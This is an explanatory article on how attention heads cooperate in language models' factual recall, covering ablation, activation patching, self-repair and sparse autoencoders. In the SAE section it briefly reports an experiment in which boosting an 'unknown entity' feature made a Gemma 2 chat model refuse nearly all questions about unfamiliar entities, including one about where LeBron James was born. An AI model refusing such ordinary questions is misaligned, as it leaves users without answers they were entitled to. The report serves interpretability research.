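# Using sparse autoencoders to study how attention heads cooperate in factual recall

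## Attention heads, factual recall and sparse autoencoders

Factual recall is a language model's ability to complete a sentence with a fact that the sentence does not contain. Given the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a capable model assigns a high probability to "basketball" as the next word. The link between the athlete and the sport has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain such behaviour through the computations inside a network, has studied factual recall closely. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Several heads can take part in recalling even a simple fact, and it is hard to tell what each one adds. Researchers can investigate this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal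 activity into many rarely active parts.

### Inside a transformer

Current language models are, with few exceptions, transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of numbered blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Neither layer overwrites the vector at a position. Each computes an update and adds it:

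$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after block $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the update from the attention layer and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the update from the MLP layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector $x_i^{\ell}$ the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus every update so far. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

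The model predicts "basketball" from the residual stream at the last token, "of". That vector starts as the embedding of "of" and contains no information about Jordan. MLP layers process each position separately, and only attention heads move information between positions, so any information about Jordan must reach "of" through them.

Each attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel, and the work of a head falls into two parts. The QK circuit (for query and key) determines where the head looks. It multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, multiplies the residual stream at the current and every earlier position by a matrix $W_K$ to get keys, and takes the dot product of the query with each key. A softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, converts these products into attention weights:

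$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The constant $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. The OV circuit (for output and value) determines what the head moves. A matrix $W_V$ turns the residual stream at each position into a value vector, and the head adds these up in proportion to the attention weights:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

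This short vector $z$ is the head's output before its last step, in which the output matrix $W_O$ maps it back to the full width of the residual stream. In practice, software stacks the $z$ vectors of all $H$ heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies that by one large $W_O$. As Elhage and colleagues point out, cutting the large matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result:

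$$a_i = W_O\,[z_i^1; z_i^2; \dots; z_i^H] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h z_i^h$$

The outputs of a layer's heads add up, and each head has its own section of the long vector, so we can ask how much of any pattern in that vector belongs to each head.

Suppose one head at "of" puts a weight of 0.8 on "Jordan" and spreads the rest over the other tokens. The head's QK circuit sets these weights, but they don't show what information the head moves from "Jordan" to "of". The weights would be the same whether the head carries "basketball", carries "Chicago", or only marks the subject as a person. Attention weights are therefore weak evidence about a head's function.

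Each neuron in an MLP layer compares the residual stream at a token position with a pattern and, if they match well, adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of the match. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the common interpretation of the layer as a memory, in which the patterns are keys and the added vectors are stored values.

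After the last block, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream at "of" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Circuits and how to test them

Researchers look for circuits. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as the smallest part of a model's computational graph that still faithfully reproduces its performance on a task. Many papers use the term more loosely, for any path through heads and MLP layers that accounts for a behaviour. Describing the circuit for the Jordan prompt would mean identifying the heads and MLP layers involved, the positions at which they act, and which of them feed into which.

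Ablation is the crudest way to test such a claim. The researcher removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many texts, and measures how far the probability of "basketball" falls. A large fall suggests that the model depends on the component. A small fall is harder to interpret, because later layers sometimes compensate for the loss (self-repair). Setting an output to zero can also put the rest of the network into a state that does not occur in training, in which case some of the fall has little to do with what the component normally does.

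Activation patching avoids part of this trouble by swapping in activations from a second real run. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used three runs. The clean run processes the prompt as it stands. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "Michael Jordan", so that the model usually loses the answer. The third run repeats the corrupted one but restores a single activation $h$ to its clean value, and the recovery in the probability of the right answer measures how much that activation matters:

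$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{corrupted, with clean } h}(\text{basketball}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{basketball})$$

Meng and colleagues call this the indirect effect. Another common way to corrupt the run is to replace the subject with a comparable one, such as an American football player, which keeps the sentence natural and changes only the fact.

Direct logit attribution needs no intervention at all. The final residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logit of "basketball" splits into one term per component:

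$$\text{logit}(\text{basketball}) = \sum_c w_{\text{basketball}} \cdot f_c$$

where $f_c$ is the vector that component $c$ added at the last position and $w_{\text{basketball}}$ is the row of $W_U$ for that token. (Transformers also rescale the residual stream just before this step, and the method treats the scale as a constant.) Many papers use the difference between two logits instead. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), for example, scores each component by how far it favours one form of a verb over the other. For the Jordan prompt the natural contrast would be "basketball" against "football", which cancels whatever merely promotes sports in general. The method is cheap and exact for what it covers, which is the direct route from a component to the output. A head that gathers "Michael" into the position of "Jordan" gets no credit at all, since it adds nothing at "of",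 yet the model may well need it.

### The three-stage account of 2022 and 2023

Two groups used these tools to develop an account of factual recall that later work still starts from. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, the residual stream at the last token of the subject after layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points. MLP layers accounted for most of the effect at that token, with a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention, while attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They hypothesized that middle MLP layers recall the properties of the subject, and that attention at higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

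*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) divides factual recall into three successive stages, based on tests of GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with about 1,200 queries each.

1. **Enrichment.** Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at its last token, here "Jordan".
2. **Relation.** Information from the words that express the relation, here "plays the sport of", reaches the last position.
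3. **Extraction.** Heads in later layers attend from the last position to the subject and write the one attribute that fits the relation.

Geva and colleagues found evidence for the first stage by projecting the residual stream at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and listing the top 50 tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, nearly half of the listed tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the updates of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

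To find the order of the other two stages, they blocked attention from the last position to chosen tokens, over a window of several layers at a time. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last position before the attribute does.

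The role of attention heads is most visible in the third stage, when the model extracts the answer. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 queries, the update from at least one attention layer at the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top token; for MLP layers the figure was 31.3 per cent. In the attention cases, the answer ranked only around 1,000th, on average, when the subject's own vector was read in the same way, so the attention layer selects the answer and does not merely copy the vector. Heads also seem to store some of the knowledge themselves. In 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the value and output weights of some head mapped a token of the subject's name directly to the attribute. This conflicts with Meng and colleagues' proposal that MLP layers store the facts and attention simply copies them.

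In about a third of the queries, no attention layer had the answer as its top token. In some of these, MLP layers supplied the answer. In others, several heads may each have made a contribution too small to stand out alone. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) develops this additive view of recall.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that projecting onto the vocabulary is also only an approximation, and a poor one in early layers. Their blocking method can miss information that moved between positions in earlier layers.

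Later studies support this account more for some models than others. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar circuit in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Early heads merge the name into its last token, and later heads extract attributes and move them to the final position. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues on the smaller Gemma model. But Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the early-MLP pattern only in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than MLP layers at the subject's last token.

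The evidence for that result is mixed. Restoring the early attention layers in Qwen had a large effect, but severing them had almost none. The paper attributes this to a weakness of the severing method and then uses a third method, zeroing five layers at a time. The result still suggests that the enrichment stage depends on the model family. The measurements concern the subject's last token, so they don't test the extraction stage.

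### Why heads and neurons are hard to read singly

A list of the components that matter for the Jordan prompt would still not explain much. The list may be long. Late in the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, Hakimi and colleagues counted 423 heads that contributed to processing simple factual sentences, though their threshold for counting a head was low. A single head can also serve many facts. The busiest extraction heads that Geva and colleagues examined held hundreds of subject-attribute pairs in their weights. We would learn little about what such a head is doing on this prompt from knowing that it is active.

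Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps rarely do much harm because few properties are present in any one text. The need for superposition is especially strong in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

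If this picture is right, the meaningful units of analysis are directions rather than single neurons or single coordinates of the residual stream, and nobody knows in advance which directions matter.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that searches for such directions. The researcher runs the language model over a large body of text, collects the activation vectors $x$ from one place in it, and trains the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. The version that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used has an encoder,

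$$f(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and a decoder,

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $f(x)$ is much longer than $x$, and the function JumpReLU sets each of its entries to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta$. Each column $d_k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of $x$. A feature is one such direction together with its activation $f_k(x)$, the strength with which it is present in a given vector. Training minimises

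$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds a constant $\lambda$ for each active feature. Many earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead, which is easier to optimise but tends to make the active features too weak.

The reconstruction is never perfect, so the honest way to write an activation is

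$$x = \sum_k f_k(x)\,d_k + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(x)$$

where the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ holds whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Any analysis that looks only at features leaves this part of the model's activity unexplained.

Two standard measures describe how good an SAE is. L0 is the average number of active features per vector,

$$\text{L0} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

and lower values mean descriptions that a person can more easily take in. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when the researcher replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ during its run:

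$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Each $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token: $L_{\text{clean}}$ with the original activation, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ with the activation set to zero. With made-up values of 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, an SAE would recover 7.6 of the 8.0 increase in error caused by zeroing, or 95 per cent. When zeroing greatly increases the error, even a poor reconstruction can score well. The two measures also trade off, because allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but makes it harder to interpret.

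Neither measure shows that the model uses a feature as a variable. Showing that requires interventions, and some features pass this test. In Gemma 2, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found one feature that is active on names the model has facts about, such as "Michael Jordan", and another that is active on names it does not recognise, such as the misspelt "Michael Joordan". Artificially raising the second feature's activation in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model made it refuse nearly all questions about unfamiliar entities. In one example, it also refused to say where the basketball player LeBron James was born.

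An SAE can be trained on vectors from any point in the model. The usual choices are the residual stream between blocks, the output of an MLP layer, and the output of an attention layer, taken either as the stacked $z$ vectors before $W_O$ or as the summed update after it.

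## Four ways in which heads can cooperate

Several heads at "of" may all matter for the answer "basketball" but cooperate in different ways. Each might contribute part of the evidence (addition). One might prepare information that another uses (composition), or act as a backup for another (redundancy). Or the meaning might appear only in the sum of their outputs, with no single head writing anything recognisable (a shared unit). A small numerical example of each shows the differences.

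Addition is the simplest case. Suppose "football" would lead "basketball" by 2.5 logits without the heads, and each of three heads adds 1 logit to "basketball". With all three heads, "basketball" leads by 0.5, but removing any one of them puts it 0.5 behind. Each head's output is readable, meaning that we could recognise "basketball" in it without looking at the other two.

With a shared unit, head A writes $b + n$ and head B writes $b - n$, where $b$ is the direction for "basketball" and $n$ is something else. The $n$ terms cancel, and the residual stream receives $2b$. If $n$ is small, "basketball" is still recognisable in either output, so the case is only interesting when $n$ is large. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda give a toy example that shows what a model could gain from this. Put into terms of sports, it sets $n$ to two units of "football" minus two units of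 "tennis":

| | basketball | football | tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A writes | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Head B writes | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When examined separately, A looks like a football head and B like a tennis head. The model answers "football" if only A is active, "tennis" if only B is active, and "basketball" if both are active, so two heads cover three sports. Researchers disagree about whether real models contain units like this.

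In composition, one head writes something that a later head uses to compute its query, key or value. Suppose head A writes a vector for "basketball" at "Jordan". Head B, in a later layer, attends from "of" to "Jordan" and copies that vector, which raises the answer's logit by 3. This is value composition, because B uses A's output to compute its value vector. In query or key composition, A's output changes where B attends. Two heads in the same layer can't compose, since they run in parallel on the same input.

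In redundancy, head A adds 3 logits to "basketball", and head B would add the same 3 but writes nothing while A is active. Removing B therefore changes nothing, and if A is removed, B adds the 3 logits instead. "Basketball" falls behind, by the original 2.5 logits, only when both heads are removed.

### Which ablations tell them apart

The next table gives the logit of "basketball" minus the highest logit among the other answers for each example. In the shared-unit example, no other answer starts with an advantage.

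| Relation | All heads intact | One head removed | Two heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (three heads) | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Redundancy | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Composition | +0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Shared unit | +2 | −1 | 0 |

Single ablations are not enough to fill in this table, because the comparison that matters is between the joint effect and the two single ones. If $E$ is the fall in the lead, then

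$$I(A,B) = E(A \text{ and } B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

is zero for addition (2 − 1 − 1), positive for redundancy (3 − 0 − 0) and negative for composition (3 − 3 − 3).

The comparison has to use logits. If we only record whether the answer is right, the three additive heads each look indispensable, since removing any of them flips the answer. If "football" had led by 1.5 at the start, the heads would do exactly the same thing but look redundant, because removing one would not change the answer and removing two would flip it.

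Shared units are harder to detect. In the table, removing both heads does less harm than removing one, because a single remaining head leaves its $n$ uncancelled. But this pattern depends on the choice of rival. Measured against "baseball", which neither head affects, the lead falls from 2 to 1 to 0 as the heads are removed, just as it would in addition. And if the effect depends on a later neuron that fires only when $b$ exceeds 1.5, removing either head stops it from firing and removing both does no further damage, just as in composition. So ablation alone can't identify a shared unit. Researchers also have to look at what each head writes on its own, over many different texts.

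A more specific test for composition is a form of path patching in which the researcher replaces A's output only in the input that B receives. If B's contribution drops sharply, B was using A's output. In the other three examples, B does not read A's output in this way, except possibly in redundancy, where B may need some signal that A is active.

The relation between heads also affects how easily a researcher overlooks one of them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats these relations as logic gates: an AND gate needs both inputs, an OR gate needs either, and an ADDER sums them. A common test of completeness removes the proposed circuit from the model and measures how much the model's output changes. Suppose the circuit contains only one of two cooperating heads. If the heads are redundant (OR) or additive (ADDER), removing the second head as well changes the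 output further, so the test can reveal the omission. If both heads are necessary (AND), removing the first already has the full effect, so the circuit looks complete without the second.

### Evidence for addition

Most of the head-level evidence on factual recall suggests that heads cooperate by addition, and it comes mainly from Chughtai and colleagues. They wrote 106 prompts by hand covering ten relations and tested them mainly on the open model Pythia-2.8B. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely next words, and it usually ranked first.

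To illustrate addition, they describe a toy model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to "true" for even numbers, another adds 1 to "true" for multiples of 3, and a fixed bias puts "true" 1.5 behind "false". Neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6, but "true" gains 2 and wins for 12, while it gains only 1 and loses for 8 or 9. Their definition of addition requires more than this example does. Several components must each raise the correct logit directly, they must differ in which other words they promote, and their sum must favour the right answer even if no component does so alone. Without the second requirement, the claim that a model uses addition would be almost trivial, since every transformer's final logits are sums and two copies of one head would qualify.

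To find out what each head contributes, they extended direct logit attribution. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its effect on the logit of a word $t$ splits into one term per source token:

$$\text{logit}_h(t) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; w_t \cdot W_O^h W_V^h x_j$$

The terms for "Michael Jordan" and those for "plays the sport of" then add up to two separate totals. A head counts as a subject head if the subject tokens supply, on average, more than ten times as much of its effect on the right answer as the relation tokens do. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and any head in between is a mixed head. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

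Subject heads extract facts about Jordan whether or not the prompt asks for them. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some still write "basketball". One of them, L22H17 (head 17 in layer 22), extracts basketball but no other sport. Relation heads write a range of answers of the right type. When the prompt asks for Jordan's sport, the most important relation head ranks "games" first and "basketball" about thirtieth, below soccer, tennis and football. Swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes did not reduce performance on average, so these heads don't seem to depend on who the athlete is. The MLP layers at "of" behave similarly and promote sports in general. The model outputs "basketball" because it is both a sport and a fact about Jordan.

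The mixed head L22H15 uses both the relation and the subject tokens. Its attention to the relation tokens adds 1.08 logits to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball". Its attention to the subject tokens adds another 0.40 to "basketball", more than to any other word. In total, "basketball" gets 1.43 and "games" 1.35, so even within this one head, the subject contribution moves the right answer from second place to first.

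The table below gives three measures of importance. The first two columns cover the whole dataset. The last two show how much the model's loss (its prediction error) rises when the direct path from one group of components to the output is cut.

| Component | Share of the ten strongest heads | Share of the correct logit | Rise in loss, "plays the sport of" | Rise in loss, "is in the country of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
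| Subject heads | 37% | 18% | 17% | 250% |
| Relation heads | 33% | 24% | 254% | 710% |
| Mixed heads | 30% | 27% | 346% | 375% |
| MLP layers | n/a | 30% | 483% | 207% |

The logit shares leave out several components that work against the right answer. The paper concludes that all four groups matter. This is fair on average, but not for every relation. Cutting off the subject heads on sports prompts raises the loss only from 0.68 to about 0.79, and cutting off the relation heads on prompts about nutrients raises it by only 11 per cent. On sports prompts, the mixed heads may supply most of the subject information needed.

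Chughtai and colleagues started out looking for shared units. They expected factual recall to be a good place to search, because a model probably knows many more kinds of fact than it has heads. But their toy example only works if the context determines which heads are active, and in Pythia-2.8B the relation had too little influence on the subject heads. A head that extracts "basketball" whatever the question is can't take part in different combinations for different questions.

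The same four groups appear in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model, Pythia-6.9B, where they are less independent. The relation head L26H6 in Pythia-6.9B writes "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attends only to the relation tokens. Blocking attention from the relation tokens to the subject made the head write the same set of sports for every athlete. Evidently an earlier head had carried the athlete's sport to the word "sport", where L26H6 picked it up. The final step is still a sum, but one of its terms, the output of L26H6, depends on composition with an earlier head.

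### Heads that feed other heads

In *Fact Finding* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind found a clearer case of composition in Pythia-2.8B itself. They used 1,500 players of baseball, basketball and American football. Each prompt began with a solved example about golf, and the team selected only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. This threshold makes lucky guesses less likely but does not rule them out.

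The team first measured direct effects at the last token. They took each component's output from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and inserted it only on the path to the final logits. A few heads had most of the effect. The six strongest attended mainly to the last token of the athlete's name or to positions such as the start of the text, where a head can attend without moving much information.

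Next they traced what these heads read at the name. Much of the effect of the second to sixth strongest heads came from the output of the strongest one, L16H20. So L16H20 acts in two places. At "of", it attends to the name and writes the sport directly into the prediction. At the last token of the name, it mostly attends to that same position and writes a signal there, which heads in later layers carry to "of" through value composition.

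*Summing Up the Facts* lists both L16H20 and L21H9 as subject heads that extract sports, and direct logit attribution assigns each its own contribution. But L21H9, the second strongest head in the Google DeepMind study, gets much of its information about the sport from L16H20. The two contributions do add up at "of", but they are not independent pieces of evidence, and removing L16H20 everywhere would weaken both. The separation between subject heads and relation heads still holds, because the shared source is on the subject side.

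Composition also starts much earlier in the model. Ablating attention in either of the first two layers severely impaired the lookup of the sport, because heads in those layers combine the parts of the name. Averaging out attention at the name from layer 2 onwards made only a slight difference. MLP layers 2 to 6 then look up the sport from the combined name, and by layer 6 a linear readout of the vector at the name is about 90 per cent accurate. A head in layer 0 may therefore be essential to every head that adds to the logit of "basketball", even if it adds nothing to that logit directly.

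The Google DeepMind team showed how much one head can do by building a classifier directly from the weights of L16H20. They multiplied its OV circuit by the unembedding vectors for the three sports and applied the result to the residual stream at the name. The classifier was right for 98 per cent of the athletes, against 100 per cent for the full model. The other heads may still matter, because the classifier chooses among only three sports, whereas the model chooses among all the words in its vocabulary. Accuracy also ignores how far the correct sport leads the others. The researchers expected the later heads to strengthen the signal, and chose accuracy because they wanted to find where the fact comes from, not measure the model's confidence.

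Some of these heads also matter mainly for one sport. L22H17 was consistently important only for basketball players, though it also mattered for some baseball players, and L19H24 was consistently important only for baseball players. So a head can be part of the circuit for one athlete and irrelevant for another, even when the question is the same.

### How the roles form during training

Which heads help recall a fact also changes during training. Hakimi and colleagues compared 40 early snapshots of OLMo-7B, taken between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens into training, with the finished model, which had seen about 2.7 trillion. In each version, they traced back through the model from the predicted word, keeping only connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then sorted the heads by how widely each contributed.

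| Role of the head | First snapshot | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General: contributes throughout the sentence | 94 | 233 |
| Relation: contributes to answers across one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific: contributes to particular answers only | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, including a few tied to entities | 113 | 423 |

General heads appear earlier than answer-specific heads and are more stable. From one snapshot to the next, a general head had a 95 per cent chance of keeping its role, compared with 48 per cent for an answer-specific head. Of the answer-specific heads, 29 per cent dropped out of the circuits.

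Part of this turnover may come from how the roles are defined. Each relation contains only 12 to 20 facts, and a head counts as a relation head once it contributes to more than a tenth of the answers. For most relations, a head therefore changes role when it goes from helping with one single-word answer to helping with two. The broad trend is more certain. As training goes on, more heads contribute to each kind of fact, and many of the new heads are narrow.

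That is consistent with addition but doesn't establish it. The tracing method measures how much each head contributes without removing any heads, so the counts would be the same if some of the 423 heads were additive parts and others were spares.

### Self-repair

The evidence for redundancy comes from ablation experiments, but it is also a reason to interpret them cautiously. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For every layer, they compared its direct effect on the model's preferred answer with the change that followed when they replaced its output with outputs from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the change was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer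 also deprives later layers of its output.

Part of the reason is that later layers compensate. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 increased its contribution to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. On average, the compensation was only partial. The effect appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could have encouraged it to develop backups.

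They also found that the model can recover some of the loss from an ablation without any spare head, which can look like redundancy. Some late MLP layers normally lower the leading answer's logit. When they ablated the attention layer that raised this logit, these MLP layers lowered it less. With made-up numbers, the attention layer might add 3 to the logit and a later MLP layer subtract 1, for a net gain of 2. After the ablation, the MLP layer subtracts only 0.2, so the logit falls by 2.2 instead of 3.

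These tests replaced whole attention layers, so they can't show which head takes over from which. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that doesn't go missing when it should:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

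Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest, to make sure that removing the head took away a real contribution. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

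A surprising amount of it comes from LayerNorm, the operation that rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, and the remaining logits grow. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation of a head in the last layer, and no other component responds,

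$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the correct word has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm accounts for possibly 30 per cent of the self-repair of direct effects.

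This share has little to do with cooperation between heads. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by nearly the same factor, so it can't change which word comes first. If a rival in the example has a logit of 14.5 and the head doesn't affect it, the ablation reduces the correct word's lead by the full 0.5, from 0.5 to zero. Measuring the lead over a close rival therefore removes most of the LayerNorm effect, but it leaves the compensation by later heads and MLP layers, which is what matters for redundancy. Chughtai and colleagues avoided that compensation by cutting only the direct path to the logits, so later components couldn't respond. Their figures measure what each group of heads contributes in the intact model, but don't show whether the model could do without it.

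### Causes that single ablations miss

Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes cases in which testing components one at a time misses a cause completely. In a standard example from philosophy that the paper uses, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If both rocks hit at the same moment, removing either throw alone would not save the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and prevents Billy's from having any effect, they call it preemption.

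Backup heads and the Hydra effect are forms of preemption. The active head corresponds to Suzy and the spare to Billy. Removing only the spare does nothing, so a researcher can find it only after removing the active head, and may still miss it if a third head can take over. In overdetermination, both heads are active and saturate what they feed into. For example, either head might be enough to drive a later neuron close to its maximum, so removing one barely changes the neuron's activation.

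Removing heads in combination could solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. OLMo-7B's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which switches off each component it finds and leaves it off while looking for the next. This works well for backup heads, because removing the active head reveals the backup. It helps less with overdetermination, where the first step may find nothing to remove.

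Researchers could also insert activity instead of only removing it. Suppose two heads can each produce "basketball" and removing either has no effect. A researcher could take one head's output from the Jordan prompt and insert it into a prompt about a football player, where neither head is writing "basketball". If the model's answer shifts towards "basketball", that head can cause the shift, even though removing it alone had no effect.

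It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Mueller notes that researchers had documented preemption in large language models, but not yet simultaneous overdetermination, and that when one effect in a neural network has several causes, they are usually additive. Each cause then has a measurable effect of its own, so ablating them one at a time will find it if the threshold for counting an effect is low enough. When there are hundreds of small contributions, as in OLMo-7B, the choice of threshold affects how many are counted.

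Composition poses a separate problem. Head A may change what head B does, and B may change the answer, yet removing A may leave the answer as it was. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved him, but without the boulder he would have survived anyway. A researcher who keeps only heads with a measurable effect on the output would drop A, and then could not explain what B receives.

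## Finding attention-layer features and assigning them to heads

Ablating a head shows how much the model depends on it, but not what information the head carries. Direct logit attribution reveals more about that information, but only in terms of the next words the head's output favours. This works for a head that writes "basketball", but is less helpful for one that marks the text as a question or marks a name as repeated. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, use SAEs to describe both kinds of output. They train an SAE on the output of a whole attention layer (an attention-output SAE), then calculate how much each head contributes to each feature.

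### One SAE for all the heads in a layer

GPT-2 Small, the model studied most, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. At every token position, each head produces a $z$ vector of 64 numbers. The method first joins a layer's 12 vectors end to end into one vector of 768 numbers, $z^{\text{cat}}$. An SAE then learns to rebuild this vector from a few features, each with a direction $d_k$ of length one.

Most of the GPT-2 SAEs have 24,576 features, or 32 per dimension, and those for layers 5 and 7 have twice as many. Kissane and colleagues trained them on web text in sequences of 128 tokens. Each SAE took one night to train on a single GPU. During training, they periodically reset features that almost never activated, so that these did not waste space in the dictionary.

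Training a separate SAE for each head would tie every feature to one head by construction, but it could miss features that heads produce together. In the earlier example, head A writes $b + n$, head B writes $b - n$, and "basketball" emerges only in the sum. An SAE that receives only A's output can learn $b + n$, which looks like football, while an SAE that receives both outputs can learn a single feature with one slice for A's part and another for B's. Kissane and colleagues chose the joint version because they wanted a method that would still work if the model represents some features as combinations of several heads' outputs.

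The joint version has the opposite bias. The sparsity penalty favors using one feature over two, so if two heads regularly write at the same time, the SAE may learn a single feature that covers both. A feature that spreads over several heads therefore doesn't prove that there is a shared unit.

The SAE could also be trained on the summed update after $W_O$. Since $W_O$ is linear, Kissane and colleagues expect to find the same features on either side of it. They chose $z$, the vector before $W_O$, because each head still has its own section of it. After $W_O$, the outputs of all 12 heads share the same 768 dimensions, so a feature's direction no longer shows which head supplied which part of it.

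### Two ways to split a feature between heads

Every feature direction in such an SAE splits into one slice per head, $d_k = [d_k^1; \dots; d_k^H]$. Head attribution is the length of one slice as a share of the total:

$$s_k^h = \frac{\|d_k^h\|_2}{\sum_{m=1}^{H}\|d_k^m\|_2}$$

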